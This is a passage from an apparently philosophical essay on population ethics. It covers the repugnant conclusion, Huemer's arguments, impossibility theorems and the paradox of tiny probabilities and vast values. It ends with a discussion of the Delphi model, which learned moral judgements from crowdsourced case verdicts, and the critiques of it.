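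Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested how Americans recruited online make such comparisons. In one experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100, the best bliss imaginable, with a larger population at a lower level. The researchers told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think long and hard. In the table, 4 means that the two populations are equally good, and lower numbers mean that the smaller one is better.

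| Larger population | Its total, compared with the smaller population's | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Both sides can find support in these results. Reflection moved people towards the larger population, as Huemer would expect. Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion hardly changed their answers, which suggests that they were not taking in the numbers. But after reflection they still preferred, on average, 1,000 people to a billion whose lives were halfway between neutral and perfect bliss. None of the larger populations had lives barely worth living, but Caviola and colleagues think it likely that people would also prefer the smaller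 population if the larger one did.

Of the 622 recruits, 96 misunderstood the scale and thought that a person at zero would be extremely unhappy, although the instructions described zero as neutral. This fits Huemer's suspicion that people underrate lives near zero. The main analysis excluded these recruits, but the overall pattern was the same with them included.

In another experiment, participants compared populations with equal totals, such as 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40. Only 47% recognised that the totals were equal. Participants preferred the population with the higher average, even those who had done all the calculations correctly, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain the preference.

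Caring about averages also led participants to the much stranger judgement that it is better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffer slightly less than everyone else and so raise the average. Beckstead treats the opposite verdict about his two Hells as obvious. If the same concern with averages explains people's preference for small, happy populations, that preference is weaker evidence against Z.

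The experiments also offered only two populations at a time. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the research in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 Population ethical intuitions*, suspects that people's views about adding happy or unhappy people depend heavily on which other populations are available. Someone who compares only A and Z may answer differently from someone who also considers A+.

### Do the principles hold for huge populations?

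Benign Addition may be an overgeneralisation of the kind Huemer warns about. Few people who accept the principle have in mind a case like A+, where the newcomers outnumber the original people by 99 to 1 and live at level 1 while the original people live at 101. It is more natural to think of a village where everyone prospers and a few more children are born who are also contented.

Benign Addition also relies on an evaluation, that adding a life that is good for the person who lives it doesn't make the world worse. This goes beyond the formal principle it resembles, that adding something valuable improves an outcome if nothing else gets worse. Some philosophers reject the evaluation because they think a life must reach a critical level above zero before it makes the world better.

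Modal Pareto doesn't fully answer them. Huemer says A+ is better whether we count the newcomers' interests or ignore them. But someone who believes in a critical level can hold that adding a life at 1 makes the world worse even though it is good for the person who lives it. If each such life made the world very slightly worse, we would hardly notice the effect of one, and because we grasp large numbers poorly, we might not notice the effect of 99 million either. The bias that Huemer blames for the verdict against Z could therefore also make Benign Addition look better than it is.

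The other evaluative principle also applies to an unusual case here. We usually imagine that the rich stay comfortable when a society becomes more equal, but in the step from A+ to Z, a million people fall from 101 to 3 so that 99 million can rise from 1 to 3. In 1986 Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes a change bad even if it brings great benefits.

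Huemer answers that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, others are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to the singer Enya. It is therefore hard to see where an unbridgeable gap could arise. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, also uses small steps. He divides the move towards equality into many steps, and in each one the worse off gain more than the better off lose. Anyone who accepts transitivity but objects to the whole move has to object to at least one step.

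### Huemer's other arguments

Huemer has further arguments that don't use Benign Addition. In one, Jon and Mary are considering having a third child, who would have a good life but make them slightly worse off overall. A friend says it would be better if they didn't, which sounds reasonable. They have the child, Sally, and everything turns out as they expected. Twenty years later, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born, which sounds unreasonable as well as offensive. Since the facts are the same, Huemer thinks both remarks must be true or both false. He trusts our second reaction over the first, because we find it hard to sympathise with people who don't exist yet. But our sympathy for people who do exist might equally distort the second reaction.

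Another argument divides a benefit among people in stages. Huemer starts with one person who has a well-being level of 20 for five minutes. He argues that it would be just as good for her to have a level of 10 for ten minutes. It would be equally good if she lived for only the first five minutes and a new person lived for the other five, and still equally good if both people lived at the same time. The population has now doubled and its average well-being has halved, but the outcome is no worse. If we can repeat these steps at other levels, a large enough population can make up for any fall in average well-being.

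Many people will resist the stage where one person's life ends early and another person takes her place. It seems worse to lose a life than never to get one. Huemer replies that the same pleasure occurs for the same length of time either way, but this reply assumes that the value of a world depends on how much well-being it contains and not on whose lives continue.

Huemer takes several independent lines of argument as a reason to revise a verdict. But his own arguments are not fully independent, because they all rely on something like the idea that a new person with a worthwhile life can make up for a loss to someone else, or at least doesn't make things worse. If that idea is mistaken, they probably all fail.

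### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

The most obvious way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to judge worlds by their average well-being, but this implies that adding one person whose life is not worth living can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people each have a well-being of 100. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 99.9, while adding 1,000 people at 1 lowers it to 50.5.

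A critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion but has a similarly unwelcome implication. Suppose the level is 10, and a life below it reduces the world's value by the amount it falls short. Each life in Z then counts as −7, for a total of −700 million. A world of one million people in torment at −100 totals only −110 million, so on this view Z is much worse than that world. Parfit (2016), in *Can we avoid the repugnant conclusion?*, thinks it unfair to call such an implication sadistic, because people who accept it would regret that anyone had to suffer. But he can't see how the implication could be true.

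Others hold that each additional happy life is worth less as the population grows, so that the total value of happy lives never exceeds some ceiling. Huemer objects that almost nobody thinks additional miserable lives matter less in this way. Suppose we repeatedly create one person with a welfare of −10 and a million people with a welfare of 10. If happy lives could never be worth more than a trillion units in total, then after 100 billion repetitions the misery would cancel out all the happiness, and further repetitions would make the world worse, even though only about one person in a million would be unhappy.

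According to a principle from the philosopher Jan Narveson, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. This also rules out the verdict that Z is better. As Huemer interprets the principle, however, it implies that creating ten billion people in constant agony would not make the world worse if everyone who already existed gained slightly. The new people would have no level of well-being if they were never created, so existing couldn't be worse for them.

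A defender of the verdict against Z may hope that someone will find a better theory. Gustaf Arrhenius's impossibility theorems limit that hope. Huemer's derivation already shows that no theory can satisfy its three principles and avoid the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius proves similar results from other conditions, many of them very weak. One is that a population is better than another of the same size if its members are all equally well off and are better off than anyone in the other. Another is that, for some number of terrible lives, adding them is never better than adding any number of lives worth living. Each condition seems almost undeniable by itself, but the theorems show that no ranking of populations satisfies all of them.

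This is worrying, as Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) explain in *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?*, because if our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, at least one of them is false, and it may seem that no moral theory can be justified. That inference goes too far, because a contradiction among several beliefs gives us a reason to drop one of them, not all. But given the theorems, a philosopher who rejects the repugnant conclusion must accept some other implication that seems clearly wrong.

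*One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009) notes that the earlier theorems all include a condition that excludes the repugnant conclusion, so someone who accepts the conclusion can escape them. But adding up well-being also leads to the very repugnant conclusion, which many people find worse. A world where a million people live in torment at −100 and 201 million live at 1 has a total of 101 million. World A has a total of 100 million, so the Total Utility Principle ranks the world with the tormented people higher. Huemer accepts the principle, so he is committed to this ranking.

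Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every plausible theory implies some version of the repugnant conclusion. They include cases in which we add people to a population that our choice doesn't affect, such as everyone who lived in the past. Suppose 1,000 people have already lived at −10. Adding ten people at 100 would raise the average to about −8.9, but adding 10,000 people at 1 would raise it to 0. So even averaging can favour many lives barely worth living over a few excellent ones. Spears and Budolfson conclude that the repugnant conclusion can't help us choose between theories. A critic could reply that some versions are more repugnant than others. Someone may be untroubled by using many mildly good lives to offset past misery and still refuse to give up A for Z.

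### Parfit's appeal to imprecision

Parfit kept looking for a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. In his 2016 paper, he tries to defend a strong form of lexical superiority, on which some very good lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living. Views of this kind seem to require a point on the scale of quality of life where no increase in numbers can make up for even a slight fall in quality.

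Parfit hoped to soften the break by allowing imprecise comparisons. A great poet and a great novelist, for example, may be only imprecisely equal. Neither is greater, but they are not exactly equal, because a slight improvement in the novelist's work wouldn't make the novelist greater. If populations of different sizes are sometimes only imprecisely equal, a long series of populations could lead from excellent lives to barely worthwhile ones without each population being better than the one before.

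Imprecision does not help much with Huemer's three worlds. Suppose A is better than Z. Z is also better than A+, because the same people have more total well-being and share it more equally. By transitivity, A is then better than A+, even though A+ is better for everyone in A and everyone else in it is glad to be alive. Imprecision could help someone who says only that Z is not better than A and that the two are roughly on a par. But they must still deny that A+ is better than A, and they have given up the original verdict that Z is worse than A.

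James Fanciullo argues, in *Imprecise lexical superiority and the slightly less repugnant conclusion* (2019), that Parfit's proposal leads to a conclusion nearly identical to the one Parfit wanted to avoid. Parfit also assumed that additional lives don't lose value as the population grows. Karsten Klint Jensen argues, in *Weak Superiority, Imprecise Equality and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), that this assumption appears incompatible with the lexical view, and that imprecision doesn't solve the problem.

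The argument that Parfit was trying to escape in 2016 moves along a continuum of populations. The philosopher John Broome says it commits a "continuum fallacy", which he also finds in arguments that move through gradually lesser harms from a death to a headache. Even if he is right, his objection doesn't apply to Huemer's derivation, which uses only one intermediate world and so doesn't depend on a continuum.

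### The joint statement of 2021

In a paper published in 2017, shortly after his death, Parfit called some of his earlier reasoning about the repugnant conclusion a mistake. He now thought that we can't justifiably reject a strong argument just by saying that its conclusion is implausible. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) cite this remark in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a statement by 29 philosophers, economists and others, including Beckstead, Broome and Tännsjö.

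The signatories agree that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agree that being able to derive the conclusion from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of theories deserve attention and may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about why it should matter less. Some think bias makes the verdict against Z unreliable, or that the impossibility theorems are strong arguments for accepting the conclusion. Others doubt that the meaning of "a life worth living" is clear enough for anyone to assess the conclusion.

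Readers objected to the statement in an online discussion, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021). One thought it sounded a little like an appeal to authority, and another pointed out that the signatories had not surveyed their field, so thirty equally prominent people might disagree. Dean Spears, a signatory, replied that the paper takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in interdisciplinary research. The objection is fair if anyone uses the number of signatures as evidence that the conclusion is true. But the statement shows that many specialists no longer treat avoiding the conclusion as a requirement, and readers can assess the reasons it gives.

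### Being surer of the verdict than of the argument

Someone might grant that every premise looks true and still say it is more obvious that Z isn't better than A. Philosophers call this a Moorean reply, after G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by saying he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than of any premise in their arguments.

This reply commits a person to considerable doubt about Huemer's principles. The verdict that Z is not better than A can't be true if all three principles are, so someone who is 95% confident in the verdict must have doubts about the principles that add up to at least 95 percentage points. She could be 68% confident in each principle, which leaves 32 points of doubt about each. If she were 90% confident in each, her doubts would add up to only 30 points, and she could be at most 30% confident in the verdict.

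However, she doesn't have to be more confident in the verdict than in every premise. If she is 80% confident in each of the three premises, her doubts add up to 60 points, so she can consistently be up to 60% confident in the verdict. She may then reasonably think the argument probably goes wrong somewhere, even though she finds every premise more plausible than the verdict.

Huemer accepts that such replies are sometimes justified. We can know that things move without being able to say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. We see and measure motion constantly, and we have no good explanation of why we would all seem to see it if it weren't there. But nobody has observed which of A and Z is better, and we have explanations of why A would seem better even if it weren't. Nye's slaveholder could also say that he is surer of his verdict about Mildred than of any principle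 about harm, so confidence alone can't justify the reply. It is justified when the person has good grounds for that confidence and no strong reason to think the verdict is unreliable.

### When to bite the bullet

This suggests some questions to ask before accepting an implication that seems clearly wrong:

- Is there a reason to doubt the verdict that doesn't come from the theory it threatens?
- Do the premises survive the scrutiny that we applied to the verdict?
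- Would the alternatives cost at least as much?
- Does accepting the implication mean only believing it, or also acting on it?

Judged by these questions, it is more sensible for an average utilitarian to reject the theory than to accept that Hell Two is better than Hell One. We can see that adding people in torment makes things worse without having to grasp vast numbers, since the population can be as small as we like. Averaging also looks much less plausible once we apply it to miserable lives. And we lose little by giving it up, because someone can care about the quality of good lives without thinking that more torment could improve a world.

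The case for accepting the repugnant conclusion is stronger. Research on how people judge large numbers gives us an independent reason to doubt the verdict against it, although the preference for smaller populations survives some correction for insensitivity to numbers. The alternatives all seem to have serious drawbacks, and the impossibility theorems give us reason to expect that new ones will too. The case is weaker on the argument's premises, because although transitivity is well supported, Benign Addition may appeal to us partly because of the same insensitivity.

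Huemer says only dogmatism could justify keeping the verdict. That seems too strong, because his arguments share an assumption that a believer in a critical level can reject. But rejecting it has implications unwelcome enough that it seems reasonable to think the repugnant conclusion is probably true. The case for the full Total Utility Principle is weaker, since the principle also implies the very repugnant conclusion. Someone could accept that Z is better than A without accepting that enough lives at welfare level 1 can outweigh any amount of torment.

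People who believe that Z would be better need not aim for it. If a planet could support 10 billion people at well-being level 50 or 40 billion at level 3, the smaller population would have the higher total well-being, 500 billion units against 120 billion. Huemer expects the same of real populations because, beyond some size, crowding and scarcity would reduce total well-being faster than extra people added to it. Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that disputes in population ethics may make little difference to the available climate policies.

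Turning A into Z would take 97 units from each of the million people already living in A. A deontologist could agree that Z is better and still forbid the change. A consequentialist has no such reason to refuse, but must consider the risk of being wrong about Benign Addition, since the change might ruin a million excellent lives without making the outcome better.

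## Tiny chances of vast value: when every option is hard to accept

Huemer compares worlds as if we could pick one and be sure of getting it, but real choices usually involve risk. The Total Utility Principle sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, so a large enough prize can seem worth pursuing however unlikely we are to win it. This further implication is hard to accept, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way of avoiding it is very hard to accept too.

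### The devil's offers

They imagine that you are dying and that there is no afterlife. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. If you accept, he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. Every further swap multiplies the prize by 10 and your chance of getting it by 0.999.

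| Swaps made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

Within an hour, you have made 50,000 swaps with the devil. Your chance of winning is now 0.999 multiplied by itself 50,000 times, or about 2 in 10^22, so you almost certainly die that night.

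Each swap looked sensible because it offered ten times as many years for a 0.1% lower chance, but together the swaps exchange a guaranteed year for almost certain death. Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the paper compares excessive caution to staying at home and running out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops.

The problem remains even if extra years eventually stop being worth anything, perhaps because of boredom. The devil could offer to save other people's lives instead, and the ten-billionth person he saves has as much to lose as the first.

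### Recklessness, timidity or a circle

Beckstead and Thomas turn the story into a general argument. They call a view reckless if it implies that, for any sure prize and any chance above zero, that chance of winning some larger finite prize would be better. They call a view timid if it implies that, however strictly we define "slight", there are cases where no increase in a prize can make up for a slight fall in the chance of winning it.

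If you are not timid, then for any ticket you hold, some bigger prize would make a 0.1% lower chance of winning worth accepting. About 27,600 such steps take you from certainty to one chance in a trillion. Each ticket is better than the one before, so by transitivity the last is better than the first. The same reasoning works for any sure prize and any chance above zero, so you are reckless. The only way to avoid both recklessness and timidity is to deny transitivity.

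The argument has the same form as Norcross's chain from a death to headaches, but its steps lower a probability instead of the severity of a harm. Beckstead and Thomas think this is an advantage because probability has a well-understood numerical structure with no natural boundary between high and low, while the structure of well-being is more mysterious.

Someone who gives up transitivity can prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. But whichever ticket she holds, she would rather have a different one. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they think it is reasonable to become more confident in rejecting it, because their paper raises new problems for recklessness and timidity but none for giving up transitivity.

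### What a timid person has to believe

The most natural explanation of timidity is that there is an upper limit to how good a prize can be. On the standard theory of choice under risk, an option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On this theory, a view is timid if it sets an upper limit on value and reckless if it doesn't.

A limit leads to extreme caution even when no tiny probabilities are involved. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would take you very close to the limit, and you must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you ten billion years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10^80 years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Because the extra years add almost no value, a timid person takes the first bet to avoid one extra second of misery.

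A limit also makes the value of what we do depend on events we can't affect. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be near its limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have only trivial value.

Another way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold for ignoring it. Beckstead and Thomas try to repair the proposal by ignoring improbable outcomes only when they are unusually good or bad, and still using those to break ties. The repaired version still implies that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no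 better than creating one life with a probability just above it. It also allows long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, it implies that we should give up any sure prize for a 0.000011 chance of some larger one.

A further argument applies to all timid views. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person says that this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Now suppose the raffle is changed so that winning saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100, and 999 lives the other time. This is surely an improvement, because a winner almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one from the smaller. After a thousand changes in all, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change is an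 improvement, this final raffle must be better than the original. The timid person denies that it is better, so they must also deny that at least one of the changes is an improvement.

### What a reckless person has to believe

Most people find it absurd to swap a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Beckstead and Thomas don't put much weight on that reaction, because we find it hard to grasp such enormous prizes and may be unable to stop wondering whether the devil is cheating. Their main objection to recklessness is that it conflicts with other principles.

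One of these conflicts comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Every prize is finite, so the gamble is better than any prize it can pay. Suppose there are two independent gambles of this kind. You would rather have the first gamble, still unplayed, than any prize the second might pay. It seems to follow that the first gamble is better than the second, even though both offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

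This breaks the principle that if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless view leads to gambles like these, even if it isn't based on expected value theory. To keep the principle, a reckless person would have to deny the even more obvious claim that a gamble is at least as good as another if it would turn out at least as well whatever happened.

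Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite value. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are very confident, but not certain, that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to build an extremely good society or to search for ways to achieve infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue until they were certain that infinite value was impossible.

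People who are unsure whether recklessness is right may still face these results. Many philosophers would deal with moral uncertainty by adding up the scores that competing theories give each option, weighted by our confidence in each theory. If even one theory has no upper limit on its scores, the sum has none either, so someone who is 99% confident in a timid theory would still choose recklessly. Beckstead and Thomas say we could treat this as an objection to the scoring method. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

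### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that are certain to save one person from dying of malaria or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He holds that the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, and he would say the same if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

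He admits that this is counterintuitive but argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings are undercutting defeaters for our reaction to the donor's choice, but they concern risks that come true often enough that we would be foolish to ignore them. They don't show that it is a mistake to ignore a chance that will almost certainly never come true for anyone.

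Wilkinson argues for his view without assuming expected value theory. He assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, and he argues that multiplying all the values in a set of gambles by the same number then shouldn't change how we rank them. Suppose a timid person would give up saving one life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some vast number, but would never give up saving 1,000 lives for such a chance, however many lives it might save. She violates this principle, because if we multiply every value in the first choice by 1,000, she should also give up the 1,000 lives for the same chance of saving 1,000 times the vast number.

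She could avoid the inconsistency by saying that no prize with a one-in-a-trillion chance is better than the smallest sure benefit. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower one is better than the tiniest benefit at the higher one. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in probability could matter so much.

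A timid person can answer that caution may reasonably increase with the stakes, so risking 1,000 lives is not just a larger version of risking one. Wilkinson finds this strange if each life adds the same amount to the total. He makes a good case that timidity fits badly with adding up lives, but someone who believes in an upper limit on value has less reason to accept his principle about multiplying.

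Wilkinson also discusses two replies to recklessness by other philosophers. In one, Nick Smith argues that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so we must let them treat a small enough chance as zero. Wilkinson responds that the cut-off would need a margin of error too, and so would each new cut-off, until we were free to ignore everything.

Bradley Monton points out that maximising expected value gives good results only over many repetitions, and that we live only once. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so even very unlikely gambles will succeed for somebody. That seems too optimistic for a chance of 1 in 10^100. If ten billion people each took such a gamble every second for a trillion years, they would make only about 3 × 10^29 attempts. His reply works better if, as he thinks plausible, the universe contains infinitely many people making decisions.

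Like Beckstead and Thomas, Wilkinson objects that timid views make our choices depend on remote events. On some of these views, a donor might need to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do. In his "Indology Objection", Wilkinson adds that people with timid views often fail to rank options the way they know they would if they learned more.

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this objection together with Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant events. The Indology Objection is less damaging to timidity if recklessness has a similar problem, and the two St Petersburg gambles suggest that it does. A reckless person knows that she would prefer the first gamble whatever she learned about the result of the second. But she can't prefer it now, because the gambles are identical. A defender of recklessness could restrict the requirement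 to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. The restricted requirement may be true, but it is less compelling, because the original seemed convincing without mentioning the number of outcomes.

### Beckstead's mixed strategy

Beckstead had already discussed the paradox in his thesis, where it threatened his main conclusion that what matters most is how our actions affect the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. His argument puts no upper limit on the value of the future, so it implies recklessness and the obsession with infinite value. He says he has no solution, but we may have to make decisions about the far future before anyone finds one.

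He rejects the suggestion that we go back to relying on intuition, because the paradox shows that our intuitions conflict and so gives us no reason to trust them more. But he is also wary of applying one theory everywhere. He compares moral theories to software, which is most likely to fail in a setting its developers haven't tested, when it receives extreme inputs, or after someone has patched a fault without understanding its cause. Infinite value is both an untested setting and an extreme input, and an upper limit on value looks like a hasty patch.

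Beckstead therefore recommends different theories for different problems. For finite outcomes, he keeps the theory that sets no upper limit on value. He assumes that whatever is best for the far future also gives our descendants the best chance of achieving infinite value, if that is possible. If this assumption seems wrong and we have to weigh finite against infinite value, he would use a timid theory. So in practice he mostly ignores infinite prizes but not vast finite ones. He says that recklessness about finite prizes doesn't deeply disturb him.

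He knows that this combination is inconsistent. He points out that Niels Bohr's model of the atom dominated physics for over a decade, although physicists knew it was inconsistent, because it explained more than its rivals. Mathematicians also kept using Cantor's set theory after discovering contradictions in it, taking care not to derive nonsense from them.

One standard objection to inconsistent preferences is that someone could exploit a person who has them by selling her a series of swaps that leads back to where she started, charging her for each one. Beckstead replies that people notice this happening and stop. This is a good defence of the strategy as a temporary policy, since a consistent theory may give worse advice than an inconsistent one used with care.

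The strategy is harder to reconcile with Beckstead's advice to rely less on intuition. He tells us to use each theory where its implications are plausible, and we need intuition to judge that. Physicists could test where Bohr's model worked, but Beckstead admits that ethics has few external checks. His comparison with software helps, because we can tell that a case is extreme without disliking a theory's implications for it. But 10^50,000 years of happy life is an extreme input too, so the comparison doesn't explain why he trusts the theory for vast finite prizes. His conclusion about the far future also depends on trusting the theory there, which is a reason to examine that choice more closely.

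### Is it arbitrary to stop?

Some of the reasons for accepting the repugnant conclusion also apply to recklessness. We have independent grounds for doubting our reaction to tiny probabilities, and the alternatives have serious drawbacks. But recklessness conflicts with a principle about comparing gambles that seems as secure as most of the premises supporting recklessness. Huemer's preference for formal principles doesn't settle the matter, because timidity violates Wilkinson's rule about multiplying values, recklessness violates the principle about comparing gambles, and both principles are formal.

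There is also no limit to what a reckless person might give up. She would sacrifice a guaranteed paradise for billions of people to get an arbitrarily small chance of something valuable enough. If recklessness is a mistake, she will almost certainly have destroyed the paradise for nothing. Accepting a principle's implausible verdict seems least defensible in a case like this, where equally strong principles conflict and following one of them could mean losing any amount of value.

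A defender of recklessness will object that stopping is arbitrary. Suppose you accept the devil's 400th swap, which leaves you with a 67% chance of winning, and refuse the 401st. Both swaps multiply the prize by ten and lower your chance by 0.1%, so the reason to accept the first seems to apply to the second. If you refuse only because you don't like where the swaps are leading, you resemble the slaveholder who makes an exception he can't explain.

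One answer is that the boundary is vague. Beckstead and Thomas mention this possibility for views that ignore small probabilities, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. Quinn's self-torturer has to stop turning up the current at some point, even though no particular setting is the right one. But vagueness explains only why we can't locate a boundary, not why there should be one, which is what the defender of recklessness is asking.

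Someone who stops can defend stopping as a sensible policy, but she can't claim to have found a true theory, because she has no principle that tells her which swap to refuse. The reckless person also has to make an exception. She gives up the principle about comparing gambles when there are infinitely many possible prizes, and she still needs to explain why it should fail there.

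## Language models taught by cases and by written principles

Someone making a series of bets with the devil can notice where a principle is leading and refuse the next bet, but the developer of an AI system has to decide in advance what will guide it. Language models learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and they pick up moral opinions of every kind from it, including prejudiced ones. Developers can train them further on people's verdicts about particular cases, on written principles, or on both. But the verdicts may share a bias, and the principles may be vague or mistaken.

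### Delphi's 1.7 million judgements

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a model trained almost entirely on verdicts about cases. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The researchers trained Delphi on it, starting from a model that could already answer common-sense questions. Users could type in a short description of an act and get back a verdict such as "it's rude".

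Nobody gave Delphi a list of principles, but its verdicts changed with small details. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It rated throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meatball as rude.

On Norm Bank examples that it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that GPT-3 reached 82.8% with examples in its prompt, and that GPT-4 reached 79.5% without any. These comparisons reveal little about current models, which are much more capable.

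The researchers also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple acts. When a detail made people's verdict better or worse, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and it moved by the right amount 74.5% of the time. In another test, the variety of the training examples mattered more than their number. Training on a mixture of simple acts, such as speaking, and more complex ones, such as speaking loudly in a library, gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for training on seven times as many examples of simple acts alone.

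These results support Dancy's claim that a learner can extend moral verdicts to new cases without first learning a principle. But the trained model may contain a pattern too complicated for anyone to state, and the new cases were quite similar to the old ones.

Jiang and colleagues started with cases for two reasons. First, general rules conflict. Someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying but obeys the rule against hurting loved ones, and neither rule settles which matters more. Second, researchers who choose the principles impose their own values, whereas they have less discretion when they use a large collection of other people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues admit that they could not avoid making some moral choices themselves.

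The Delphi paper traces its method to Rawls's procedure of 1951, but Rawls accepted only considered judgements, a much stricter standard than Delphi's. Much of Delphi's material came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans, then judged short descriptions of such situations.

### Where Delphi failed

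Members of the public soon found verdicts that few people would defend. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, and spending $15,000 or $15 million as okay. The verdict became "wasteful" only at $15 billion. These answers are consistent with one another, but they imply an absurdly high limit on acceptable spending. Users also got racist and sexist answers, and within days the researchers added a disclaimer to the website.

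Delphi had trouble with exceptions too. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports the researchers' own example of running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry never should. Telling the two apart requires knowing which reasons for haste are serious enough to change the verdict.

The researchers give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual description that can lead Delphi into mistakes people rarely make. People know that jobs can't make up for genocide, although they have probably never considered this case. Delphi had learned from ordinary situations, in which a good purpose often does improve an act. Critics of particularism see a similar weakness in moral skill, which may work well in familiar cases and fail without warning in strange ones.

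### Predicting a verdict and endorsing it

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to the whole approach, partly because of the data. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk when allergic to soy was "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgement. Its answer about drinking coffee as a Mormon was "you shouldn't", which presumably reports a religious rule. "Should" can refer to what a person wants, to their goals or to a set of rules, and it is often unclear from a short question which is meant.

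Jiang and colleagues reply that they included social conventions deliberately, because some moral psychologists have recently found no clear line between moral and conventional norms. Including conventions is reasonable in a record of people's norms. But a user who reads "it's bad" still can't tell whether the act is wrong, rude or merely unhealthy, and should act very differently in each case.

The more serious objection is that a description of people's moral views becomes a prescription once a machine uses it to answer moral questions. Talat and colleagues argue that a system like Delphi can at best imitate the population that supplied its data. Disagreements within that population are part of what a researcher would describe, but they are a problem for someone who wants to know what to do, and averaging the conflicting verdicts doesn't solve it. Ethics develops through debate and dissent,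 including dissent from majority opinion.

A similar system trained on the judgements of white Southerners in 1850 might have predicted their verdicts on slavery with 92.8% accuracy, but that would have been no evidence that the verdicts were right. Delphi's score has the same limitation. If the crowdworkers who supplied the training examples share a prejudice with those who supplied the test examples, learning it raises the score.

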